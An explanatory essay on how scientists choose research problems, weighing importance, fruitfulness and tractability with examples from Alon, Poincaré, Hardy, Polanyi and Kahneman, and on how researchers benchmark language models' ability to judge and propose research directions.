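# Human judgement in choosing research problems, and how far AI matches it

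## What a researcher decides when choosing a problem

Research taste is the judgement scientists use to make research decisions for which there is no sure method. They use it to decide which question to work on, whether an odd reading deserves a month of attention, and when to give up on a stalled project. The first of these decisions, called problem selection, is the largest. A scientist who chooses a question badly can do every later step correctly and still learn very little.

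Scientists mostly teach this judgement by example. In *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, the biologist Alon (2009) complained that his profession seldom discusses the subject openly and leaves young researchers to learn it by watching their teachers. He thought some of them instead choose whatever looks likely to get into a valued journal. The subject has lately drawn much wider interest because AI systems can now do much of the work that comes after choosing a problem.

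### One student, three projects

A doctoral student joining a microbiology laboratory might have three projects to choose from. The first is to repeat growth measurements the laboratory has already made, using a second species of bacterium. It would take about six months and would almost certainly work. The second is to find out why a few cells the student saw on a plate survived a dose of antibiotic that should have killed them all, even though their descendants were as vulnerable to the drug as the other cells. That might take three years. The third is to build a more precise instrument for measuring a quantity whose value nobody disputes, which would take four years.

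The survivors are a possible project only because somebody noticed a question. Other people in the laboratory may have seen the same plates and thrown them out as contaminated. There is no procedure for noticing questions, but Alon suggests that those that keep coming back for months or years are more likely to make good projects than ideas from the past few days.

Next the student has to judge the problem's importance (how much it would matter to have the answer), its fruitfulness (how much further knowledge the work is likely to lead to) and its tractability (the chance of real progress). Alon uses just two criteria. He calls the expected gain in knowledge "interest" and the ease of the project "feasibility", which he would measure in something like expected time to completion. Feasibility depends on the skills and equipment at hand, so a question that is reasonable for one laboratory can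 be hopeless for another. He also warns that problems that look easy on paper are often hard in practice, and that those that look hard on paper are nearly impossible.

Two scores for each project are enough to rule some out. The student can drop the instrument, which would take longer than the survivors and teach less. Alon's general rule is to drop any problem that another problem beats on both scores. The remaining problems are known in optimisation theory as the "Pareto front". The growth measurements and the survivors are both on it, since the first project is quicker and the second more interesting, and choosing between them depends on how much weight each quality gets. For Alon, that weighting changes over a career. A new student needs an easy problem, because quick results build confidence, and can take on something more interesting the second time. A postdoctoral researcher has little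 time and needs a problem that is both feasible and interesting. The head of a new laboratory, who may spend ten years in a field, can look for a grand challenge that divides into many smaller projects.

The diagram is imprecise because both coordinates are guesses. If the survivors would really take six years, the instrument is faster and goes back on the list. Interest is also partly personal. Alon advises researchers to separate what excites them from what excites the people around them, and to ask which problem they would choose if they were alone on earth. He believes this leads to better science and happier scientists, but he bases this on his experience running a laboratory, and a funding agency might reasonably want a different test.

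The researcher then decides when to commit to a problem. New students and postdocs in Alon's laboratory may not commit for the first three months, which they spend reading, talking and planning. He reasons that a typical project takes years even when it seems likely to take months, so a week spent choosing can save months later. He admits that not everyone has the time or freedom to search for so long.

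The Stanford bioengineer Michael Fischbach gives similar advice. Stanford News' *How to pick* (2024) describes a framework and a course on problem choice that he developed with his mentor, the late Christopher Walsh. In the Night Science podcast episode *Michael Fischbach and the scientific decision tree* (2024), he recommends exploring several ideas without getting attached to any, and settling early which features of a project are fixed and which can change. The student might fix either the species or the question of why some cells survive, and leave the other open. Fixing both leaves little room to adjust if the first attempt fails. Fischbach also recommends looking for an early experiment whose result would decide whether to continue. The student could repeat the treatment with a fresh batch of antibiotic, and end the project after a week if no cells survive this time.

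If it passes, the student will probably have to decide again later. Alon describes a stage he calls "the cloud", when experiments stop working, the starting assumptions look wrong and nothing makes sense. Sometimes the researcher sees a different problem in the material at hand, and if it is both more interesting and more feasible than the original goal, Alon would switch to it. The comparison should cover only the work that remains. Suppose the student has spent fourteen months on the survivors and has twenty to go, while a new question about how the cells recover would take twelve. The fourteen months are gone whatever the student chooses, so the student has to judge in advance whether twelve months on the new question would teach more than twenty on the old one.

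### Strategic and tactical judgement

Strategic judgement is choosing what to work on, such as preferring the survivors to the growth measurements. Tactical judgement is choosing what to do next within a project, such as testing a fresh batch of antibiotic before paying to sequence the cells' DNA. Both count as research taste. They differ most in how soon the researcher finds out whether the choice was good. The result of the antibiotic test comes within days, but it may take years to learn whether a project was worth choosing, and even then luck and skill at the bench will have affected the outcome. A student therefore gets hundreds of chances to practise tactical judgement for each chance to practise strategic judgement.

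Choosing the next experiment isn't always separate from choosing a problem. A researcher may decide to follow up a strange result in next week's experiment and end up changing subject.

Writers define research taste differently. Robertson (2025), in *Research Taste*, a short entry on the web forum LessWrong, equates it with the intuition that leads researchers to productive lines of inquiry. That is a little narrow, since a student who draws Alon's diagram is reasoning on paper, not just using intuition, and still has no sure method. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, include the choice of what to read and which methods to try. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, describes taste as judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before their outcomes are known, and this timing separates it from ordinary technical competence. Once the student has fixed the size of effect to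 look for and the acceptable risk of error, a formula gives the number of plates to prepare, but the student has to judge without a formula whether the effect is worth looking for.

### Judging, proposing and recognising

People who praise a scientist's taste may mean any of three abilities. One is judging, the ability to say which of several proposals is best. A supervisor does this when the student brings in the three projects, and so does a panel that ranks grant applications. In both cases, other people supply the options and the judge only has to compare them.

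Someone proposing a problem has no list to choose from. The student who saw a question in a few stray colonies came up with a problem, which even a perfect judge of grant applications might never do. Someone can also be good at coming up with problems but poor at telling which ones are good, which does little harm if a colleague does the sorting. In principle, a good enough judge could replace a good proposer by sifting through a huge number of mostly mediocre suggestions, but only if they include a good one.

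Recognising is the ability to see that a finished result matters. Nobody has to guess any longer whether the work will succeed, but someone still has to judge whether the result explains other puzzles or gives people in the field a tool they will keep using. Alon's researcher in the cloud also needs some of this ability, because the new problem comes out of results that looked like failures. A person may recognise an important theorem at once even if they could not have said beforehand that anyone should try to prove it.

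Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied the messages that academic scientists send to ChatGPT. When the scientists were exploring directions, they often asked it to propose what to investigate. When they were developing a specific question, they typically brought the question themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. An AI's skill at proposing questions is weak evidence of its skill at judging them, and vice versa.

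### How researchers test an AI system's judgement

ChatGPT runs on a language model, an AI system trained on a very large body of text to read and write. Claude, GPT and Gemini are the best-known families. On its own, a language model takes in and produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers connect it to software that acts on what it writes. The model writes a search query or a piece of code, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to produce its next action. This lets an agent search papers or run a series of experiments without a person typing instructions between steps.

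A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, so that different systems face the same test. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* points out that developers want to run these tests automatically, quickly and often, which limits benchmarks to clean tasks with a definite end. Choosing a research problem is not that kind of task. Anyone who wants to build a benchmark for it must first decide what counts as correct. This standard, called the reference answer, might be the number of citations a paper later received or an expert's preference.

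Many tests of judging involve a choice between two options. In an example from Trehan and Chopra's *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), the model reads about a project that trains AI agents to answer scientific questions by searching biomedical papers, and about its main results so far. The model then chooses between two next steps. One is to give the agents the tools that scientists use, such as following citations from paper to paper and checking how reliable a source is. The other is to let human experts approve or redirect the agents' decisions. The reference answer is the tools, because the project's researchers recommended them; Trehan and Chopra took the alternative from a similar paper. Both steps sound sensible, and a model that chooses the human experts disagrees with the project's researchers but is not necessarily wrong.

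Pairwise accuracy is the share of such pairs in which the judge picks the item that the reference answer prefers. Random guessing scores 50% on average, so a score of 60% is only 10 percentage points better than chance. Scores also vary by luck. For random guessing on *n* independent pairs, the standard deviation is 50/√*n* percentage points. With 100 pairs that is 5 points, so guessing will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of trials. With 2,500 pairs, the standard deviation falls to 1 point.

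The difficulty of the test also depends on which papers are paired. Telling a celebrated paper from a forgotten one is easier than choosing between two decent papers, so scoring 70% on one set of pairs may take less judgement than scoring 60% on another.

The order of the options can also sway language models. If the preferred item comes first in 70% of the pairs, a model that always picks the first option will score 70% without judging anything. Testers therefore show every pair in both orders, which brings that model's score down to 50%. Trehan and Chopra give credit only when the model picks the reference answer both times. Random guessing does that for one pair in four (½ × ½), so chance on their measure is 25%. A score of 40% would be well above chance on their measure but below chance on ordinary pairwise accuracy.

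Testing how well a model proposes problems requires a different design, because the model has no list of options to choose from. Zhong and colleagues give a model the literature of a field as it stood in 2025, have it write research proposals (short statements of a problem, why it matters and how to study it), and score them by how closely they match what the field published in 2026. Kanke tests several abilities separately in one exercise. An agent reads a recent paper, proposes five small experiments, estimates the probability that each will pass a threshold the agent has set, and ranks them by how worthwhile they are to pursue. A second agent then attempts all five, so that Kanke can check the forecasts even for the experiments the first agent ranked lowest.

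### Why the choice of problem matters more now

AI systems do much research work well once somebody has set the goal, especially on verifiable tasks, whose results people can check reliably, such as a formal proof or a program with tests. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Kanke cites a risk assessment in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found no evidence that any of four leading AI laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. Trehan and Chopra also observe that humans still choose the problems, and say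 this is hard to hand over because someone has to choose a direction before there is any objective to check progress against.

When only the later steps of a project get faster, choosing the problem takes up a larger share of the time. Suppose choosing takes two months and the work takes ten. If AI makes the work ten times faster, the project takes three months, and choosing goes from a sixth of the total to two thirds. Even if the work took no time, the project would be only six times faster. OpenAI expects this pattern in its own research, where the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of people's effort and become the bottleneck. To track the change, the company classifies its use of agents with a scheme from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Epoch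 AI split the tasks that require taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a promising training method, especially finely because people disagree about them.

Choosing a problem could also matter less if research becomes cheap to carry out, since a laboratory that can afford to try everything doesn't need to pick. The Nobel laureate Michael Levitt came close to this view at a conference in October 2026. 吴 (2026) reported in *人工智能拥有答案，而人类需要提出好问题* ("AI has the answers, and humans need to ask good questions") that Levitt compared science to ants looking for food, where perhaps one path in a hundred leads anywhere, and said that AI makes each attempt faster and cheaper. Yet Levitt also said that a good question is now worth more than the ability to carry out the work.

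The two remarks are consistent if attempts take little time and effort in some fields and much more in others. When a computer can run and check every attempt, trying them all may well work better than choosing carefully, and tactical judgement loses some of its value. But much of science still needs a laboratory, a clinic or a telescope with a waiting list. Introducing an interview with the Google economist Mihai Codreanu in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble (2026) describes researchers who save hours each week with AI while their backlog of untested hypotheses grows. A group that can design a thousand candidate molecules in an afternoon but make only ten a month has to choose which ten to make.

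## What makes a problem important, fruitful and tractable

Importance, fruitfulness and tractability are separate qualities. An answer can matter a great deal even if nobody can reach it, work on a problem can lead to further knowledge even if nobody solves it, and a problem can be easy but not worth solving. The three are easy to confuse because famous problems often had all of them by the time somebody solved them.

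Suppose a hurricane will hit Miami in 2056. The question of which day it will hit is important, since knowing now would save lives. It isn't tractable, because small disturbances in the atmosphere grow too quickly for anyone to forecast a storm decades ahead. It also isn't fruitful, because the date alone would teach meteorologists almost nothing.

Fermat's Last Theorem was fruitful for most of its history without being especially important or tractable. It states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Little else in mathematics depended on whether this was true, and nobody could prove it for more than three centuries. But the attempts helped create algebraic number theory, now a large branch of mathematics.

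An example of a problem that is tractable but neither important nor fruitful comes from G. H. Hardy, a Cambridge mathematician who wrote about the value of mathematics in 1940. Leaving aside trivial cases such as 1221, only two four-digit numbers are exact multiples of their own reversals: 8712, which is 4 × 2178, and 9801, which is 9 × 1089. A computer can check this in a fraction of a second. Hardy thought such facts were fine for puzzle columns but had nothing in them to interest a mathematician.

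An open problem can also lack all three qualities. The mathematician Tao (2026) gives the example of working out the 10^(10^10)th digit of pi, whose position is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. Known methods would need vastly more steps to reach it than there are protons in the universe. Anyone can guess the digit with a 10% chance of being right, but nobody could check the guess, and nothing else would change if the answer were 7 instead of 3. People can produce open problems like this without limit, but Tao thinks good ones could still run short, because most open problems show no sign of leading to further insights, or are too easy or too hard for anyone to learn from trying.

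In *Science and Method* (1908), the French mathematician Henri Poincaré asked why the digits of pi appear to follow the laws of chance. He admitted that he had nothing worthwhile to say about it, so the question wasn't tractable for him. But an answer would cover all the digits at once, and the argument might also apply to other numbers.

### What makes an answer matter

Poincaré was replying to Tolstoy, who considered science for its own sake absurd. Tolstoy reasoned that there are practically infinitely many facts, so scientists must choose among them, and if they don't choose by what is useful (above all, morally useful), they are following a whim and might as well count ladybirds. Poincaré agreed that scientists have to choose, but thought that preferring facts they can use many times was a better guide than whim or immediate use. He imagined a world with 60 billion chemical elements,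 all equally common, instead of the roughly 60 he believed existed. Almost every pebble would be made of an unknown substance, and knowledge of other pebbles would be worthless. Science is possible because the real world repeats itself, and the facts worth having are those that recur. The number of ladybirds varies unpredictably, so scientists could learn little about anything else by counting them.

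He then measured a fact's importance by its yield, meaning the amount of thought it saves. The first person to work out that 6 times 7 is 42 may have spent two minutes on it, and has since saved a billion people the same two minutes. Yield changes as knowledge grows. While a rule is new, scientists learn from cases that fit it. Once the rule is secure, they learn nothing from such cases and should look where it is most likely to fail. The microbiology student's surviving bacteria are interesting because everyone already knows that the antibiotic kills the others.

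Poincaré measured a result by how much thought it saves, which is close to what fruitfulness means here but gives little weight to an answer that saves lives but little thought. He believed that practical benefits would follow anyway, and pointed out that the twentieth century would have had no telegraph if eighteenth-century scientists had neglected electricity as a mere curiosity. The example is fair, but he chose it knowing how it turned out, and he didn't count the curiosities that led nowhere.

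Hardy called the best theorems "serious" and thought their seriousness lay in the significance of the ideas they connect. He would have objected to measuring importance by yield, because he saw a theorem's consequences only as evidence of its seriousness. He made a similar point about poetry, arguing that Shakespeare was a better poet than the playwright Thomas Otway because he wrote better poetry, not because he had far more influence on the English language.

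Hardy named two marks of a significant idea, generality and depth. The Greek proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction is general because it extends, with small changes, to the square roots of 3, 5 and many other numbers, while nobody can do anything further with the fact about 8712. To explain depth, Hardy pictured mathematical ideas as lying in layers, with the deeper ones usually harder to reach. Proving that there are infinitely many primes takes no idea deeper than divisibility, so he considered that theorem very important but not very deep. Estimating how many primes there are below a given large number takes much deeper ideas. He also warned that too much generality makes a result bland, and admitted that both notions were hard to define.

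The disagreement between the two mathematicians matters most to people who judge finished work. If importance consists of consequences, a historian can wait and count them. If consequences are only evidence of importance, the count can mislead, because a serious theorem may go unread while a trivial one happens to become popular. On either view, someone choosing a problem today must judge it by its content, because there are no consequences to count yet.

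The chemist and philosopher Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, gave more weight to subject matter than either account does. He divided the scientific value of a contribution into its accuracy, its systematic importance (its place in the wider theory) and the intrinsic interest of its subject matter. He thought physics makes up for its dull objects with precision and broad theories, while biology is less exact but studies living things, which are more interesting. A contribution can therefore be weak in one respect and strong overall. The student's proposed instrument, which would measure an undisputed quantity more precisely, would add accuracy and little else. Polanyi treated originality as a separate merit. He admired the daring and ingenuity behind the discovery of Neptune but thought it had no great systematic importance.

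Polanyi and Alon disagree about whose standards scientists should use to judge a problem. Polanyi thought a scientist judges a problem's depth mainly by the standards of the scientific community, although the scientist's own work may change them. Alon tells researchers to listen to themselves first, and expects that the more a subject interests them, the more likely it is to interest their audience. Polanyi relied on the community because shared standards keep out cranks and careless work, and he accepted that they sometimes hold back original work too. But he didn't think anyone could write the standards down in full. In an extract from his *Personal Knowledge* published as *On the Intellectual Passion in Scientific Research* (1958), he argued that scientists pick out the tiny fraction of facts worth having through a sense of beauty that nobody can define dispassionately. Without it, he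 thought, inquiry would spread into "a desert of trivialities".

Practical importance is especially hard to foresee. Hardy wrote in 1940 that relativity and quantum mechanics were almost as useless as number theory. In January 1945, Polanyi and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC radio programme what technical uses relativity might have, and neither could think of one. The first atomic bomb exploded within months. Number theory now underlies much of the encryption that protects bank payments.

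Polanyi's story is not enough to support his conclusion that nobody can steer science towards public benefit and that trying to is nonsensical. Nobody could have worked out how to build a bomb from relativity alone, and he himself wrote that a dozen or more further major discoveries had to come first. He also set aside research in industrial and government laboratories, where people aim at practical results all the time. The examples do show that failing to think of a use for an answer is weak evidence that it has none.

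### Worth pursuing before it is worth believing

Philosophers of science have written more about choosing theories than about choosing problems, but researchers often choose a problem because of the theory they have chosen. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, the historian of science Kuhn (1972) listed five things scientists want from a theory: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. By fruitfulness he meant that a theory should reveal new phenomena or previously unnoticed relationships among known ones. He called it less standard than the other four but especially important to the decisions scientists actually make.

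Kuhn thought that scientists who share all five values can still reasonably disagree, because each value is imprecise and the values can conflict. Astronomers couldn't use simplicity to choose between Copernicus, who put the sun at the centre, and Ptolemy, who put the earth there. Calculating a planet's position on a given night took about as much work in either system, but explaining the general pattern of its motion took one circle per planet for Copernicus and two for Ptolemy. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the day assumed a stationary earth to explain falling stones and water pumps.

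Kuhn notes that Copernicus's system was also no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Johannes Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. If Kepler hadn't had other reasons to work on it, nobody would have made the improvements that later gave astronomers good reason to believe it.

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan drew on cases of this kind to make a general distinction between deciding which theory to accept and deciding which approach to pursue. He judged acceptance by how many problems a theory has solved, weighted by their importance, against the difficulties it faces. He judged pursuit by the rate of progress. As von Eckardt (1990) summarises it in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, it is rational to pursue a research tradition if its theories have been getting better at solving problems faster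 than those of any rival. Suppose an established approach has solved 200 problems in a century and a new one has solved 12 in three years, all of equal importance. The established approach has the better claim to belief, but the new one is solving four problems a year rather than two, so a scientist can reasonably work on it without believing it.

The distinction is more convincing than the rule. An approach proposed last month has no rate of progress, and the Copernican system had gone decades without becoming more accurate when Kepler took it up. Applying the rule also requires weighting the solved problems by importance, so the rule can't explain what makes a problem important. Von Eckardt criticises it too, with cognitive science as the main test case. Laudan (1981), in *Philosophy of Progress*, complained that philosophers kept asking whether science ought to be as he described it, when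 his main concern was whether it is. That answers some critics, but a student with three possible projects needs to know which it would be wise to pursue.

Which problem a student should choose also depends on what other researchers are working on. The forum essay *Research Motivations and "The Division of Cognitive Labor"* describes the philosopher Philip Kitcher's argument about a field in which the evidence slightly favours one theory over another. Each scientist would be right to believe the favoured theory, but the field would do badly if everyone worked on it. Suppose exactly one of two approaches can succeed, with a 55% chance that it is the first, and half the field's laboratories are enough to carry either through. The field has a 55% chance of success if every laboratory chooses the first approach, but it is certain to succeed if they split evenly. Another laboratory may therefore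 add nothing to a crowded problem, however important the problem is.

### Whether an important problem needs an attack

In a 1986 talk to researchers, Richard Hamming, a mathematician who had worked at Bell Laboratories until 1976, treated tractability as part of what makes a problem important. He said that nobody at Bell Laboratories worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity while he was there, even though solving any of them would have brought a physicist a Nobel Prize and any amount of money. He didn't consider these problems important because nobody had an "attack", meaning a reasonable way to start.

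Hamming's definition, that a problem is important only if there is a reasonable way to attack it, is good advice for choosing what to work on now, but it is an odd definition of importance. Nobody in 1960 had a method that could read the whole human genome, so by this definition the sequence was unimportant until chemists invented the right methods. It seems more natural to think that its importance stayed about the same while its tractability rose. Hamming didn't stick to the definition himself. In the same talk he observed that great scientists keep in mind ten or twenty important problems for which they are still looking for an attack, and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one of them. To do that, they must be able to tell that a problem is important before anyone can attack it.

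Alon puts the two on separate axes, but his interest axis, the expected gain in knowledge, combines importance with fruitfulness. He also describes the opposite of Hamming's mistake. He thinks many current projects are both difficult and dull, partly because scientists assume that anything hard must be good. Polanyi's advice avoids both mistakes. He says a scientist should look for the hardest problem within reach, because a problem that is too easy wastes part of the scientist's ability and one that is too hard wastes all of it. He adds that it can be worth leaving some equipment or assistants idle to pursue a deeper problem.

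Scientists sometimes ignore a possibility that would matter enormously if it were real. In 1947 the physicist Lord Rayleigh published simple experiments in which hydrogen atoms seemed to pass far more energy to a metal wire than anyone thought possible. Polanyi believed that this, if true, would have been far more revolutionary than nuclear fission. The physicists he asked couldn't find a fault in the experiments, yet none of them believed the result or thought it worth repeating. Polanyi later judged that they had missed nothing. They were multiplying the result's importance by its probability, so even a revolutionary result merited little attention when it was almost certainly false.

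### Comparing two projects by expected value

Multiplying in this way gives a rough formula for comparing projects. Let *V* be the importance of the answer, on any scale the researcher likes, and *p* the chance of finding it. Let *S* be the value of the tools and further knowledge that the work may leave behind, and *q* the chance that it does. If the project takes *T* years, its expected value per year is

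(*p* × *V* + *q* × *S*) / *T*

Suppose project A has a 2% chance of producing an answer worth 100 in two years, and project B has a 50% chance of producing an answer worth 10 in one year. Counting only the answers, A has an expected value of 1 per year and B has 5. If work on A also has a 60% chance of producing tools worth 20, whether or not anyone solves the problem, A's expected value rises to 7 per year, which is more than B's.

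| Project | Expected value of the answer | Expected value of the tools | Years | Expected value per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, answer only | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | not counted | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | none | 1 | 5 |
| A, with tools | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | 0.6 × 20 = 12 | 2 | 7 |

Nearly all of A's value now comes from the tools. Even if the problem were impossible, A would be worth 6 a year and would beat B, so Hamming's test would reject a project that is worth doing. Poincaré had described this kind of gain when he wrote that a mathematician whose false starts reveal a likeness between one problem and a much larger class of problems has won "a new power" and not just a new result. Tao's digit of pi, by contrast, scores nothing in either column.

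A's lead disappears if the chance of useful tools is 40% instead of 60%. The comparison is also unfair to B, because it counts the possible by-products of the risky project but not those of the safe one. If B had just a 10% chance of producing tools worth 20, the two projects would tie at 7.

The time a project takes depends on how soon the researcher can tell that it is failing. Suppose a three-month experiment would show for certain whether A can succeed. The researcher would stop there in 98 cases out of 100, so the average time spent would be 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × 0.25 = 0.285 years. Even with no tools, A would then be worth about 7 a year (2 / 0.285) and would beat B. Fischbach's advice to look for an early, decisive experiment therefore matters so much for long shots. The calculation assumes that the researcher can move straight on to another problem as good as A, which may not be true.

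Expected value is also an average over many attempts, and a doctoral student usually gets only one. A funder that backs 100 independent projects like A has an 87% chance of seeing at least one solved (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), while a student who takes on one has a 98% chance of not solving it. So A can be a good choice for the funder and a bad one for the student, unless the tools alone are enough for a thesis.

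### What the formula leaves to judgement

Every number in the formula is somebody's judgement. Without the tools, A would tie with B if its chance of success were 10% instead of 2%, and hardly anyone can tell those chances apart for an unsolved problem. One project can't show which estimate is right, because it would probably fail either way. Fifty similar projects would produce about one success at 2% and five at 10%, but there are rarely fifty similar important problems to compare.

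The calculation can still help by showing which judgements the ranking depends on. Two colleagues who disagree about A can find out that they agree about its importance but differ about the tools. The calculation also separates different kinds of disagreement. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects to calling standards for choosing theories, such as Kuhn's, "values", because the word suggests that people choose them freely and that two people can differ without either being wrong. In choosing problems, the word fits only some of the inputs. If two researchers disagree about how long an experiment will take, at least one of them is mistaken, but perhaps neither is if they disagree about whether a treatment for a rare disease matters more than a theorem about primes.

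A second difficulty is that the formula puts importance, fruitfulness and tractability on one scale. A scientist may be able to rank projects on each without knowing how to combine the rankings. Suppose importance puts three projects in the order X, Y, Z, fruitfulness puts them in the order Y, Z, X, and tractability in the order Z, X, Y. X beats Y on two of the three criteria, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so going by the majority of criteria doesn't produce a consistent overall ranking.

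The economist Kenneth Arrow proved, originally for voters, that no rule for combining several rankings of three or more options into one can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the order of two options shouldn't depend on how a third one ranks, and another is that no single ranking should always determine the result. The philosopher Samir Okasha applied the theorem to Kuhn's values. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* explains that Kuhn thought the values leave the choice of theory partly open, while Okasha's argument implies that they can't determine it at all. The paper argues that this threat disappears if we take seriously the role Kuhn gave to subjective judgement.

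A simpler reply for problem selection is that Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only the order of the options, while the formula also uses how much better one is than another. The researcher then has to justify valuing A's answer at 100 and B's at only 10. One test is whether they would welcome a 10% chance of having A's answer as much as having B's for certain. A researcher who can't answer even roughly can use Alon's method, which needs no common scale and drops any project that another beats on both interest and feasibility. That method can't choose between A and B, because one is more interesting and the other more feasible.

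Polanyi was confident that scientists can compare the merit of work even between fields as distant as astronomy and medicine. Each scientist understands only a small part of science but can judge work in neighbouring fields, and these overlaps link all of science in chains. He thought this kept standards uniform and allowed funders to move money from fields with a poor yield to more promising ones. This plausibly explains how neighbouring specialists come to agree, but small differences in standards between neighbours could add up to a large difference between distant fields, and Polanyi gave no measurements to rule this out.

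The formula also can't be applied until someone has identified a problem, and some discoveries answered no question that anyone had asked. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 when he noticed a screen glowing near the electrical discharge tube he was experimenting with. Nobody could have estimated the value of finding them beforehand. Less dramatic cases may be common. Commenting on Alon's account of researchers who lose their way and find a new problem, Wilke (2014), in *How to develop a research question, Part II*, writes that they usually find the solution to a problem they weren't aware of when they started, but gives no count to support this. If Wilke is right, projects often fail to deliver the value expected from the original answer, and it makes sense to give more weight to what else the work might turn up.

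The formula can include the chance of unforeseen discoveries in *q* and *S*. A researcher who can't foresee X-rays may still have good reason to think that a new instrument, or a material nobody has examined, is more likely to produce surprises than a tenth repetition of a familiar measurement. Poincaré's advice to look where a rule is most likely to fail also applies. Estimating the chance is harder than including it, because people remember Röntgen's glowing screen better than the many odd readings caused by equipment faults such as a loose wire.

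## When expert intuition about research deserves trust

Most of the numbers in an expected-value formula come from intuition, and intuition about research can be a real skill or just a strong feeling. Psychologists have studied how people acquire this kind of skill. Scientists have also tested their own judgement by sending the same papers to two committees and by following grants and rejected papers for years.

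### How researchers learn to judge

A student who shows results to a supervisor every week sees which ones the supervisor asks about and which they skip. Polanyi thought science depends on this kind of apprenticeship because much of a scientist's skill is tacit knowledge, which a person uses reliably but can't fully put into words. One of his examples was recognising a face. People can pick out a friend in a crowd, but hardly anyone could describe the friend well enough for someone else to do it. If a supervisor recognises a promising result in the same way, a student can't learn the skill from a textbook and has to work with someone who has it.

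Experts can sometimes put tacit knowledge into words when they are asked about specific cases. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Researchers then asked them about particular past cases and compiled a list of the signs they had noticed. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The list became a training programme for new nurses. A research student could use the same method by asking a supervisor why they dropped a particular project, which is easier to answer than how to choose a good problem.

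Neel Nanda, an AI researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks research taste is mostly learned, although talent helps. He compares learning it to training a neural network, which starts with bad guesses and improves as it sees more examples. But a researcher sees few examples, especially of strategic decisions. Nanda therefore expects people to get better at tactical decisions much sooner, and advises beginners to rely on a mentor for strategic ones.

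His other advice is about learning more from each example. Before asking a mentor whether to run experiment A or B, the student should guess the mentor's answer and the reason for it, then look into any surprise. Nanda also recommends repeating the mentor's argument back in different words, guessing a paper's results before reading them, and reviewing each decision once the outcome is known. A student who guesses a mentor's answer at every weekly meeting gets about 50 lessons a year, while the project itself may take three years to provide one. But the student is learning to predict the mentor, and will learn poor judgement just as efficiently if the mentor has it. Nanda warns that people usually become sure of their ideas well before their intuitions are any good.

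### The conditions for skilled intuition

Kahneman and Klein started with opposite views of expert intuition. Klein admired the fire commanders he had studied, who usually considered only one course of action. They recognised the kind of fire, thought of something that would probably work, imagined doing it, and changed the plan only if they foresaw a problem. Kahneman had learned to distrust expert intuition as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he understood each candidate and could tell how well they would do, and he still felt this after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing.

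The two expected to disagree, but after several years of discussion they had a shared argument:

1. Skilled intuition is a form of recognition. Something in the situation acts as a cue, and the cue brings back what the expert learned from similar situations.
2. Recognition works only if the environment is regular enough for some cues to go reliably with some outcomes.
3. The expert must also have had a chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.
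4. Confidence doesn't show that these conditions hold. It depends largely on how well the evidence fits together, and flimsy evidence can fit together very well.
5. Anyone deciding whether to trust an intuition should therefore look at the environment and at the expert's chances to learn it, and ignore how sure the expert feels.

A regular environment can still be uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but better bets win more money in the long run, so players can learn to make them. People can't learn to predict the price of a single share in this way, because any public information that predicted a rise would already have raised the price. Long-term political forecasting seems equally hopeless. Kahneman and Klein cite a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which, after fifteen years, highly educated experts had done no better than untrained newspaper readers.

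In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. An early twentieth-century physician often sensed that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease, and every case seemed to confirm his skill.

Experts are also skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Auditors who are good at checking unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky found a similar gap when they asked experienced methodologists and statisticians how many cases an experiment needs, which researchers have to decide all the time. The respondents, including two who had written statistics textbooks, followed their intuition rather than rules they certainly knew, and got it wrong. Kahneman and Tversky advised researchers to calculate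 the number.

The argument gives conditions for skilled intuition but no measure of how regular an environment has to be or how much feedback is enough. Applied to research, these conditions provide a rough prediction of when intuition deserves trust, and that prediction needs testing.

### Quick feedback and slow feedback

The microbiology student's tactical decisions meet the conditions fairly well. Bacteria in a controlled environment behave much the same from week to week, and results come quickly. After enough experiments, the student may sense that something is wrong with a plate before knowing what it is.

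Even researchers who waited to see how every project turned out would struggle to tell useful cues from luck, because they see too few projects. Suppose that problems with a certain feature succeed 40% of the time and problems without it succeed 20% of the time. That feature would be a very useful cue, but a researcher would have to see about 80 projects of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary statistical test. A supervisor with six students, each finishing one project every four years, sees 45 projects in total over a thirty-year career.

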